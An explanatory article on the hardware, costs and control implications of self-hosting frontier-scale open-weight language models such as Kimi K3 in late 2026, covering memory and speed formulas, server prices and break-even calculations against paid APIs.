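# Running frontier-scale AI models locally: hardware costs, who can afford it, and what it means for access and control

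## What it means to run a frontier-scale model locally

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Most people use one through an app, which sends their text to a company's servers and returns the model's answer over the internet. Some developers also publish their models for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run them on machines they control. People call this running a model locally, or self-hosting it. The developer then has no technical control over how the model is used.

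Frontier-scale models are close in ability to the best publicly available models. In 2026, they usually have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the largest open ones have 2.8 trillion. Small models run on a laptop, but frontier-scale models need far more powerful hardware.

### Weights, tokens and accelerators

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, usually referred to as parameters when people count them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights stay fixed. They are stored in files that can be copied like any others, and anyone who has the files can run the model.

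Running a trained model is called inference. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The software converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, 93 in K3, each of which combines it with its own weights. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process to get the next one. A thousand-word answer takes about 1,300 rounds.

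An ordinary processor is slow at the multiplications needed to run a model. An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does thousands of them at once and has fast memory attached. If the weights do not fit into one accelerator's memory, the software spreads them over several, which must then keep exchanging intermediate results.

In a dense model, every weight is used to produce every token. The largest open models use a mixture of experts instead: most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, plus two that always run. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, only 104 billion, less than 4%, are active for each token. The *Zhejiang Daily* reporter 祝 (2026), in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, compared Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 to a factory with 2,400 employees that sends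 the 95 best suited to each job. The comparison works if all 2,400 have to be on site, because the next token may need different experts and a machine has to keep every expert in memory to answer quickly. The owner must therefore buy enough memory for all the parameters, even though only the active ones determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation rounds it to a coarser scale that needs only 8 or 4. Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that Amazon released on December 1, 2026, is a 2.22-terabyte download at 16 bits, 1.17 terabytes at 8 and 626 gigabytes at 4, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory. Rounding keeps the number of parameters the same but discards information, so quality can suffer. To limit the loss, Moonshot applied the rounding during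 the later stages of K3's training, and it publishes the model with 4-bit weights.

### The open-weight models of December 2026

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. It need not be open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access.

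Developers often announce an open-weight model some time before they post the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sorts the ten highest-scoring models of September 1 by openness and uses a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped". The weights for every model in the table below are now on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post them.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Total parameters | Active per token |
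|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |
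| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 285 billion | 13 billion |

Moonshot posted the K3 weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on July 27, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K3.1 Pro is K3 after a further round of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on November 5. Alibaba's Qwen team includes its flagship's sizes in the repository name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The V4 figures come from DeepSeek's model card (2026). The April version of V4-Pro was a preview, and the final version followed on August 13, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The Hugging Face header for Amazon's *Ergo* lists 598 billion parameters instead of 1.1 trillion, most likely because the site counts two 4-bit weights packed into one byte as a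 single number.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also belongs in this group, though its weights were released later than the model itself. Z.ai launched the model in August and reported that it had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The weights were due two weeks later, after an additional safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, attributed the delay to cybersecurity risk. Z.ai did publish the weights, and by October Lambert was listing GLM-5.3 among the key open-weight models and citing the licence in its repository. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters.

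The gap between these models and the best closed ones depends on the test. Amazon (2026) ran K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a public benchmark of programming tasks, where it scored 77.9 against 75.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On private programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 78.7. Developers can tune a model towards a public benchmark, knowingly or not, so the private result probably deserves more weight. Even so, a model that scores 58.6 on those private tasks can do a large share of real programming work, so an organisation might want its own copy.

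### Four ways to use a large model

Who controls a model in use depends on where it runs at least as much as on whether its weights are public.

| Way of using the model | Who holds the weights | Who receives the prompts | Who can change or switch off the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model through a host's API | The host, and anyone else who downloads them | The host | The host |
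| Open-weight model on rented accelerators | The user, on a cloud company's machines | The user | The user, though the cloud company can end the rental |
| Open-weight model on owned hardware | The user | The user | The user |

An API gives customers paid remote access to a model on a provider's servers, normally at a price per token. With a closed model, the provider is the developer or a cloud company under contract with the developer. Customers send prompts and receive answers, but do not get access to the weights.

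Open-weight models are also sold this way, by the developer or by any other company with accelerators and a copy of the weights. The customer has no more day-to-day control than with a closed model, because the host still receives every prompt and decides what runs. When it released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and announced that from September 14 it would send all requests for V4-Pro, its larger model, to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek cited tests in which the new model was better, faster and cheaper. That may well be right, but a company that had tuned its prompts to V4-Pro got a different model whether it wanted one or not. Anybody who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it. The main advantage over a closed model is that a dissatisfied customer can look for another host or start self-hosting.

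A user can also rent accelerators in a cloud company's data centre, copy the weights onto them and run the inference software there. Prompts go to that software, and the cloud company does not receive them as part of its service. But the company still owns the machines. It can end the contract, and someone with full control of a computer can in principle inspect what is in its memory.

An organisation that owns its hardware has sole control over it and pays for all the electricity, repairs and security. If the machines are in the organisation's own building or data centre, the setup is called on-premises, the strictest sense of "local". The software is comparatively easy to set up. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install vLLM, a free program for running models, and another to start it. The resulting server accepts requests in the same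 format as OpenAI's API, so applications written for a hosted model need little change.

A single model can be available in several of these ways at once. Customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). The second option may be less convenient because Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easy the model would be to run elsewhere at first.

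Open-weight models don't have to run locally, so their popularity is weak evidence of local use. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites a rise in open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through a gateway run by the software company Vercel, from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten busiest in August. But these gateways pass requests on to hosted models. Their figures leave out models running on an organization's own hardware, such as a server in a hospital basement, and almost all the use they do count runs on computers the user doesn't own.

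Researchers also use hosted versions of open-weight models. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) compared nine open-weight models with three closed ones on a test built from Japanese financial exams. They ran none of the models locally. They used the open-weight ones through OpenRouter, with eight hosted by their own developers and DeepSeek's hosted by DeepInfra, an independent provider.

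### What a host can enforce

Developers publish usage policies that set out what people may do with their models. A developer that hosts its own model can enforce these rules, such as a ban on writing malicious software, by identifying customers, filtering their requests, monitoring use, closing accounts, and updating or withdrawing the model.

Before granting access, a host can require a name, a payment method or proof of which organisation the customer belongs to, and it can reserve its most capable models for customers it has checked. It can also use these records to connect requests that look harmless on their own.

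Every prompt and answer crosses the host's servers, so the host can use separate software to block a request or hand it to a weaker model, a step known as a fallback. Moonshot AI ran into this when it compared K3 with closed rivals on 80 programming tasks, some of which touched on cybersecurity. It reports 13 fallbacks and one refusal for Claude Fable 5, and ten refusals for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that involved its "cyber guard". Because these were a developer's benchmark tasks rather than attacks, the numbers also give some idea of how filtering affects legitimate users.

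Providers can monitor for patterns across many requests, after the fact if necessary, and act on what they find by closing accounts. A banned customer may come back under another name, which is one reason identification matters.

The developer of a hosted model can update or withdraw the model itself. If someone finds a way to get harmful answers from it, the developer can retrain it or tighten the filters, and every customer gets the new version at once. If that isn't enough, the developer can take the model offline. DeepSeek made its September switch for commercial reasons, but a developer could use the same mechanism in an emergency.

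All six powers depend on requests passing through the developer's machines. When another company hosts an open-weight model, that company acquires the powers and decides whether to use them. A cloud company that only rents out accelerators can still identify its customer and close the account, but it can see only that the machine is busy, not the prompts, which a host can see. People who run the model on their own hardware have no intermediary. The legal terms also differ. DeepSeek binds users of its API to terms of service, while people who download V4 receive it under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence.

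Publishing weights is also hard to undo. A developer can delete the repository but not the copies others have made, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. The developer has sole control only until release, and Z.ai used that control when it held back GLM-5.3. Some safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are trained into the weights and so come with the download. Experiments can test whether these safeguards withstand attempts to remove them.

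For now, hardware is the obstacle to using a model after downloading it. Anyone with a fast connection and enough disks can download the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 within days. For running it, Dell lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. At the largest scale, DeepSeek invites customers planning a 2,000-GPU deployment to get in touch. What does such equipment cost, and which governments, firms and universities can pay for it? Once they have paid, how many of the host's six powers are left?

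## Calculating the hardware a large model needs and its price

Anyone who knows a model's size and a machine's specifications can work out whether the model will fit by calculating how much memory it needs. A second formula gives a rough estimate of the highest speed at which the machine could produce text for a single user.

### How much memory a model needs

*Memory needed = total parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead*

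The weights usually take up the most space. A byte is 8 bits, so a billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits each, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits.

The KV cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in every layer that refers back to earlier tokens. The model uses these lists to produce each new token, and recomputing them every time would be very slow. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one.

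The cache can take more memory than the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, needs about half a megabyte of cache for each token. In *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026), the model's weights took 454 GiB on an eight-GPU server and left 106 GiB for the cache (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Serving 128 conversations of 32,000 tokens each would take 2,016 GiB of cache. The server has room for six of these conversations at a time, and the others have to wait.

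Overhead covers working space for intermediate results, buffers for exchanging data between chips, and gaps in memory that the software cannot fill. It is hard to predict, so engineers leave a margin. For example, vLLM's recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 limits the program to 95% of each GPU's memory.

### How fast it can answer one user

*Highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)*

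Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. An accelerator has very little storage next to its arithmetic units, so it has to read every active weight from memory again for each new token. A chip that reads 8 TB per second can produce at most 80 tokens per second with a model that has 100 GB of active weights.

For a single user, the arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each token requires about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to 208 billion operations for Kimi K3. According to AMD (2026), its MI355X accelerator can do about 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Eight of them could finish K3's arithmetic in about three microseconds, but they take milliseconds to read the weights. K3 does some of its arithmetic at higher precision, which is slower, but not nearly slow enough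 to close that gap.

Reading from memory can remain the bottleneck with many users. *AFD-Ledger* (2026) analysed a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model handling 64 requests at once. The part of the model that refers back to earlier tokens needed 0.5 milliseconds for arithmetic and 13.1 milliseconds to read from memory.

Because the hardware reads only the active parameters for each token, a mixture-of-experts model can be much faster than a dense one of the same size. If K3 were dense, eight MI355Xs would have to read all 1.56 TB of weights for every token and could produce at most 41 tokens per second. Its actual ceiling is several times higher.

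### Kimi K3 on eight accelerators

At exactly 4 bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB, but the actual files take 1.56 TB. According to AMD's breakdown, the experts, 896 per layer, hold about 2.72 trillion parameters in total and take 1,446 GB, or 4.25 bits per weight. The extra quarter of a bit is an 8-bit scale factor shared by each group of 32 weights. Moonshot left the rest of the model, about 57 billion parameters, mostly at 16 bits, which adds 114 GB.

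Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, according to the server maker Supermicro, and so does AMD's MI355X. Eight of either have about 2,304 GB. AMD calculated how much of each chip K3 would fill:

| Use of memory on each of eight chips | GB |
|---|---|
| Weights | 205 |
| Cache for one conversation of a million tokens | 15 |
| Temporary data while reading a prompt | 1 |
| Total | 221 |
| Capacity | 288 |

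An even split of the weights would put 195 GB on each chip, but each holds 205 GB because the software copies some of the smaller matrices to every chip instead of dividing them. That leaves 67 GB per chip for overhead and other users' conversations.

Eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, with 192 GB each, have 1,536 GB of memory in total. The cloud company Spheron points out that this is 25 GB less than the model's files alone. The copied matrices and the cache need more memory still, so running the model on B200s takes two servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives 16 B200s as the minimum.

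Older chips also work if there are enough of them. vLLM's recipe runs K3 on two servers, each with eight 141 GB H200s. The cloud company Hyperstack loaded the model on 32 H100s with 80 GB each, though vLLM's launch guidance didn't include that chip. The model answered questions with its full million-token context window available.

Memory bandwidth limits K3 to just under 300 tokens per second on eight MI355Xs, which can read 64 TB per second between them. For each token, the 16 experts chosen in each layer add up to 26 GB, and the 16-bit parts, which the model always uses, add about 111 GB. Reading that 137 GB once would allow about 470 tokens per second, but every chip also has to read its own copy of the copied matrices. Each chip therefore reads about 27 GB per token, which lowers the limit to just under 300. Counting all 104 billion active parameters at half a byte each would give only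 52 GB per token and a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second, which is too high because only the experts are stored at 4 bits.

Real speeds are lower still. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300s, twice as many chips. It then reached 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and K3 checks them all in one pass. Each pass reads the weights once but can yield several tokens, so the formula gives the maximum passes per second, not tokens per second.

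### From one user to many

So a single eight-accelerator server holds K3 and can answer one person quickly. How many people it can serve at once depends on how many caches fit in memory and how much the users slow each other down.

Moonshot designed K3 to need an unusually small cache. Only 24 of its 93 layers store data for every token, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary. SGLang is another free program for running models, and its guide to K3 lists the growing part of the cache as 27 KB per token on each GPU and the fixed part as 54 MB per conversation. A million-token conversation therefore needs about 27 GB on each GPU, compared with about 105 GB if all 93 layers stored data for every token.

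Storing the growing part at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. A 100,000-token conversation, such as a long programming session, then takes about 1.4 GB on each chip. In the simplest layout, every chip keeps the same copy of the growing part, so eight chips can hold no more conversations than fit on one. Each chip has 83 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for at most 57 conversations of this length, and fewer once the software has taken its working space.

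To save time, the software processes a batch of users together and produces one token for each per pass. In a dense model, all users share one reading of the weights, but in a mixture-of-experts model they share it only partly because their tokens need different experts. If every token picked its 16 experts at random, 64 users would together need about 68% of the experts in each layer. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for a DeepSeek-style model in which each token uses eight of 256 experts; there, 64 users would need about 87%.

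For K3 on eight MI355Xs, a batch of 64 raises the data each chip reads per pass from 27 GB to about 148 GB. The maximum speed falls from almost 300 tokens per second for one user to about 54 for each of 64 users, which is still faster than most people read. The machine's maximum total output rises to about 3,500 tokens per second. These figures assume short conversations, because the chips also have to read every user's cache, which grows with conversation length. An operator can use smaller batches for faster answers or larger ones for more total output.

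For efficiency, Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators in what it calls a supernode, a group of chips with very fast links between all of them. If an operator spreads the experts over 64 chips, each chip holds 23 GB of them. Even if every chip also keeps a full copy of the rest of the model, each has 151 GB left and needs to store only the conversations assigned to it. The system could hold about 5,200 conversations of 100,000 tokens, roughly 90 times as many as the simple eight-chip layout, with eight times the chips. The real advantage is probably smaller, because overhead would reduce both numbers and cleverer software can also divide the cache between the chips in an eight-chip system. *AFD-Ledger* found a smaller gain for the Qwen model. Spreading its experts over 72 GPUs instead of four freed enough memory to raise the batch from 64 requests to 120.

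Moonshot AI's figure therefore matters mainly to companies that sell access to K3 or serve thousands of employees. The cloud company Runpod considers a single machine with eight B300s suitable for evaluation and light internal use. vLLM's recipe recommends several machines for production traffic. Nvidia's guide to K3 uses 32 H200s, though vLLM can run the model on 16. The extra GPUs leave far more memory for conversations.

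### Smaller models

GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has about 750 billion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, it takes 750 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves almost 380 GB for conversations and overhead. The 16-bit version would take 1.5 TB and need either B300s, which have more memory, or a second server. At 4 bits, the model would take about 400 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a recipe for an older Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, supports the estimate. It gives the memory requirement as about 640 GB at 4 bits and lists either eight H200s or four B300s as sufficient.

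A 35-billion-parameter model takes about 19 GB at 4.25 bits per weight, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and reads about 1.8 TB per second, so it could run a dense model of this size at up to 96 tokens per second. A desktop without such a card would keep the weights in ordinary memory and typically read them at about 90 GB per second, which would limit the dense model to fewer than five tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could reach 56 tokens per second on the same machine, which makes this design attractive to people with ordinary computers. However, a 35-billion-parameter model is much less capable than K3.

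### What the machines cost in late 2026

Large servers rarely have a public price. 冀 (2026) explains in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* that buyers usually ask for a quotation, and that the final price depends on the configuration and the contract. The best recent evidence comes from a lawsuit. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, ordered 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million, or $327,000 each. But 冀 does not specify the GPU model or the number in each server, so this price is only loosely comparable to that of an eight-B300 machine.

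Other estimates are somewhat higher. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* puts one B300 at about $53,000, so eight would cost about $424,000 without the rest of the server. Cyfuture sells GPU services and attributes the number only to "independent market estimates". Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026) reports that a B300 server in China cost about $1 million in April, after a crackdown on chip smuggling. That was nearly double the earlier price, which must have been a little over $500,000. A range of $400,000 to $600,000 seems reasonable for a server outside China.

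Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the components of Nvidia's newest rack, which links 72 GPUs, cost $7.8 million. In the previous generation, a rack's 72 B300 GPUs alone cost about $2.5 million. These are estimates of what the parts cost the manufacturer, so a customer would presumably pay more.

| Machine | Accelerator memory | What it can run | Approximate price | Basis |
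|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with one high-end graphics card | 24–32 GB | A 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | Several thousand dollars | Order of magnitude, December 2026 |
| Workstation with two to four professional cards | 192–384 GB | DeepSeek V4-Flash at 4 bits | Tens of thousands of dollars | Order of magnitude, December 2026 |
| One server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | Kimi K3 for a small group | $400,000–600,000 | Estimated from 2026 GPU and server prices |
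| Two such servers | 4.6 TB | Kimi K3 for a larger group | $800,000–1.2 million, plus networking | Twice the row above |
| 64 B300s in eight servers | 18.4 TB | Kimi K3 for a large organisation | $3.2–4.8 million, plus networking | Eight times the single server |
| Nvidia's newest 72-GPU rack | 20.7 TB | Kimi K3 for thousands of users | At least $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley's 2026 component estimate |

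Eight ordinary servers have as many chips as Moonshot recommends, but the links between them are much slower than those in a supernode, so the rack matches the recommendation more closely.

### How the memory shortage raised prices

All of these machines need memory chips, which data centres have made scarce. 冀 cites the research firm TrendForce, which found that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and expected them to rise about another 270% over 2026. Together, these increases would make server memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

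The shortage affects servers without GPUs much more than GPU servers. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report in which one person familiar with the market said that GPU servers had risen in price by 20–30% or more, while servers without GPUs had at least tripled. Memory prices affect GPU servers less because GPUs make up most of their cost. Even in Nvidia's new rack, which has 54 TB of ordinary memory in addition to the GPUs' own, memory accounts for about $2 million of the $7.8 million total.

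Rising memory prices make it harder to run a large model cheaply. In a discussion of K3 hardware, one Hugging Face user wondered about pairing 1 TB of ordinary memory with two graphics cards, which would hold the most-used experts. That approach saves money on accelerators but requires a lot of ordinary memory, the component whose price has risen most. Graphics cards have also become more expensive. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) cites an August report by Tom's Hardware that found increases of up to 39% for one Nvidia series.

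Even a signed contract may not fix the price. Server makers have asked some customers for 25–45% more on orders placed months earlier. XTX had paid Dell an extra $5 million to lock in its price, and Dell still asked for another $62–70 million, 11–13% of the contract. XTX sued in Ireland and put $70 million in escrow so that deliveries could continue. The court scheduled the hearing for December. Dell's standard terms of November 13 let it raise the price after accepting an order, or cancel the order, unless a separate agreement overrides them. But in August HPE restored price protection for orders under $1 million placed through its resellers, which would cover a small buyer's order for a single server.

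Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that financial firms were accepting the price increases because they valued the computing power so highly. Buyers who wait may not get lower prices. Fortune reported that many Nvidia-based servers shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more, and HPE expects memory to stay expensive through 2027. Every price in the table is therefore provisional.

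### Power, cooling, networking and the floor

A desktop machine plugs into an ordinary socket and needs no special room, but an eight-accelerator server draws far more power. Supermicro sells one with eight B300s, 2 TB of ordinary memory and two 6,600-watt power supplies, in a case about 36 centimetres high. Nvidia rates its own eight-B300 system at about 14 kilowatts, so running it at full load all year would use more than 120,000 kilowatt-hours.

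All this electricity turns into heat, about as much as nine portable heaters, in a space the size of a large suitcase. The fans that remove it are too loud for an office, and the room needs its own cooling. A 72-GPU rack draws roughly 120–140 kilowatts and produces more heat than air can practically remove, so it needs liquid cooling and a building with the necessary pipes and power supply.

Such a rack also weighs about 1.4 tonnes and stands on less than a square metre of floor. Engineers typically design office floors for a few hundred kilograms per square metre. Most floors can hold one server, but a full rack usually needs a data centre or a reinforced ground floor. An organisation without either can rent space in a data centre and still own the machines.

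Two or more servers running one model need a fast network between them. Supermicro's server has one network port for each of its eight GPUs. Each port carries 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, about an eightieth of the rate at which a B300 reads its own memory. To reduce traffic, the cloud company Lambda puts half of K3's layers on one server and half on a second, so the servers exchange data only when a token passes from one half to the other. An office network is too slow even with this split, and Lambda requires InfiniBand or a comparable fast network. The buyer therefore also has to budget for special adapters, cables and usually switches.

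### What the formulas leave out

The largest omission from this estimate is communication between chips. When eight chips share the work within each layer, they typically have to combine their results twice per layer, or 186 times per token in K3. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, communication would add almost 1.9 milliseconds per token to the roughly 3.4 milliseconds spent reading the weights. The ceiling for one user would then drop from almost 300 tokens per second to about 190.

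As the number of chips grows, communication between them can take up most of the time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 configurations that differed in how the servers were wired, how the software divided the model and how the network handled congestion. Communication took 89% of the completion time on average, and completion times ranged from 0.23 to 3.55 seconds. The average includes some configurations that a competent engineer would avoid, and a simulation can miss problems that occur on real machines. Still, a buyer can't infer speed from the number of chips alone.

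Software also causes problems, particularly in the first weeks after a release. At launch, K3 ran on vLLM only through a prepackaged software image, because it depended on unfinished versions of other programs. According to vLLM's recipe, K3 occasionally requests a tool, such as a web search, in a format that vLLM cannot read. The recipe recommends checking each request and retrying. Hardware calculations may also be untested in practice. AMD calculated that a million-token conversation would fit, but it tested the model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, on 1,319 school-level maths problems, and published no speeds.

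Finally, the formulas don't measure how many more mistakes a model makes when its weights are stored in fewer bits. Fitting K3 into 1 TB of memory would leave less than three bits per weight. According to the formulas, this smaller version would need less hardware and run faster, but Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit weights, not 3-bit ones.

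## Cost models of buying, renting and paying per token

A server that can run Kimi K3 costs several hundred thousand dollars. To compare buying one with paying for an API, a buyer can calculate the break-even point, when the total cost of owning the hardware equals what the API would have cost. The result depends mostly on how heavily the server is used and how API prices change.

### The standard break-even calculation

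Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models on purchased hardware with the APIs of leading closed models. APIs charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. The whole model fits in five lines:

*Hardware cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU*

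*Monthly electricity = number of GPUs × power per GPU × hours of operation × electricity price*

*Monthly capacity = tokens per second × 3,600 × hours of operation*

*Equivalent API bill = monthly capacity × (⅓ × input price + ⅔ × output price)*

*Break-even time in months = hardware cost ÷ (equivalent API bill − monthly electricity)*

Their most expensive example is Kimi K2, an older Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters. It runs on $240,000 of hardware, 16 Nvidia A100s at $15,000 each, and produces 800 tokens per second, or 507 million in a month of office hours. At GPT-5's prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, OpenAI would have charged $3,590 for the same volume. After paying $127 for electricity, the owner saves $3,464 a month and breaks even after 69.3 months, almost six years.

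The calculation gives that figure only if the hardware runs 176 hours a month and each GPU draws 300 watts. With the paper's stated values of 160 hours and 400 watts, the result would be 77 months.

| Size of model | Hardware cost | Break-even against Claude 4 Opus | Break-even against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (24–32 billion parameters) | $2,000 | 0.3–0.4 months | 2.3–3 months |
| Medium (70–120 billion) | $15,000–30,000 | 2.3–4.3 months | 18–34 months |
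| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | $60,000–240,000 | 4.3–8.7 months | 34–69 months |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because Claude 4 Opus cost almost eight times as much as GPT-5. These results are from 2025, and since then developers have replaced all of these models with better ones and hardware prices have gone up.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula counts two-thirds of all tokens as output, but most real use involves more input than output. A coding agent, for example, rereads files and its own earlier steps before writing a few lines. Pan and colleagues call a 2:1 ratio typical of real workloads, and they may have swapped the input and output shares. GPT-5 output costs eight times as much as input, so reversing the shares cuts the API bill by 41% and delays break-even for Kimi K2 from 69 months to 121.

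This recalculation keeps the capacity at 507 million tokens. A machine processes input faster than it generates output, so the reversed mix would probably raise that capacity and make the true figure somewhat lower than 121 months.

The $240,000 covers only the GPUs, not the servers, network or cooling. Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future work, but either could determine whether buying saves money. The saving of $3,464 a month comes to less than $42,000 a year, about a third of an engineer's $125,000 salary. If looking after the machine takes a third of that engineer's time, the purchase never pays off. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026), a cost study by a company that sells servers, budgets 12% of the purchase price per year for maintenance alone. At that rate, maintenance would use up more than two-thirds of the saving.

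The most important assumption is that the machine runs at full capacity throughout office hours. Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that its owner uses. At 20% utilisation, the Kimi K2 machine replaces only a fifth of the API bill but costs the same to buy.

| Assumption changed for Kimi K2 against GPT-5 | Equivalent API bill per month | Running cost per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
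| None | $3,590 | $127 | 69 months |
| Two-thirds of tokens are input | $2,112 | $127 | 121 months |
| Maintenance at 12% of the GPU price per year | $3,590 | $2,527 | 226 months |
| 20% utilisation | $718 | $127 | 406 months |
| 20% utilisation and two-thirds input | $422 | $127 | 812 months |
| Full load day and night | $14,892 | $526 | 17 months |

The 20% rows assume that a mostly idle GPU draws as much power as a busy one. If power fell in line with use, the break-even time would drop from 406 months to 346, which is still about 29 years. In the last row, an owner with enough work to keep the GPU busy on nights and weekends breaks even four times as fast.

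Few organisations have that much work. Pan and colleagues recommend large models to companies that process more than 50 million tokens a month, but that's only a tenth of what the Kimi K2 machine can produce. Using GPT-5 for 50 million tokens would have cost $354 a month, so saving $240,000 would take 56 years, even with free electricity.

### Why an idle machine is expensive

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much low utilisation costs in practice. Patil defines utilisation as the number of tokens a server produces per second divided by the most it could produce, and replaces the usual cost formula with one based on actual output:

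*Cost per million output tokens = hourly cost of the machine × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens actually produced per second)*

Most online calculators base the cost per token on the hardware's maximum speed or on the user's guess at utilisation. Assuming full use understates the cost by a factor of one divided by the utilisation, so at 20% utilisation each token costs five times as much as the calculator shows.

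Utilisation depends on concurrency, the number of requests a server is working on at the same time. Each read of the model's weights serves every request in a batch, so users in the batch split a hardware cost that a lone user would bear in full. On average, the number of requests in progress equals the number arriving per second times the average seconds each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes three seconds, the server handles about 30 at a time. The owner can raise that number only by finding more users or more work.

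Patil tested three models on Nvidia H100s, each at two levels of precision and seven request rates. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, the reverse of the mix in Pan and colleagues' formula. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model, on one GPU at $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
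|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 40% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

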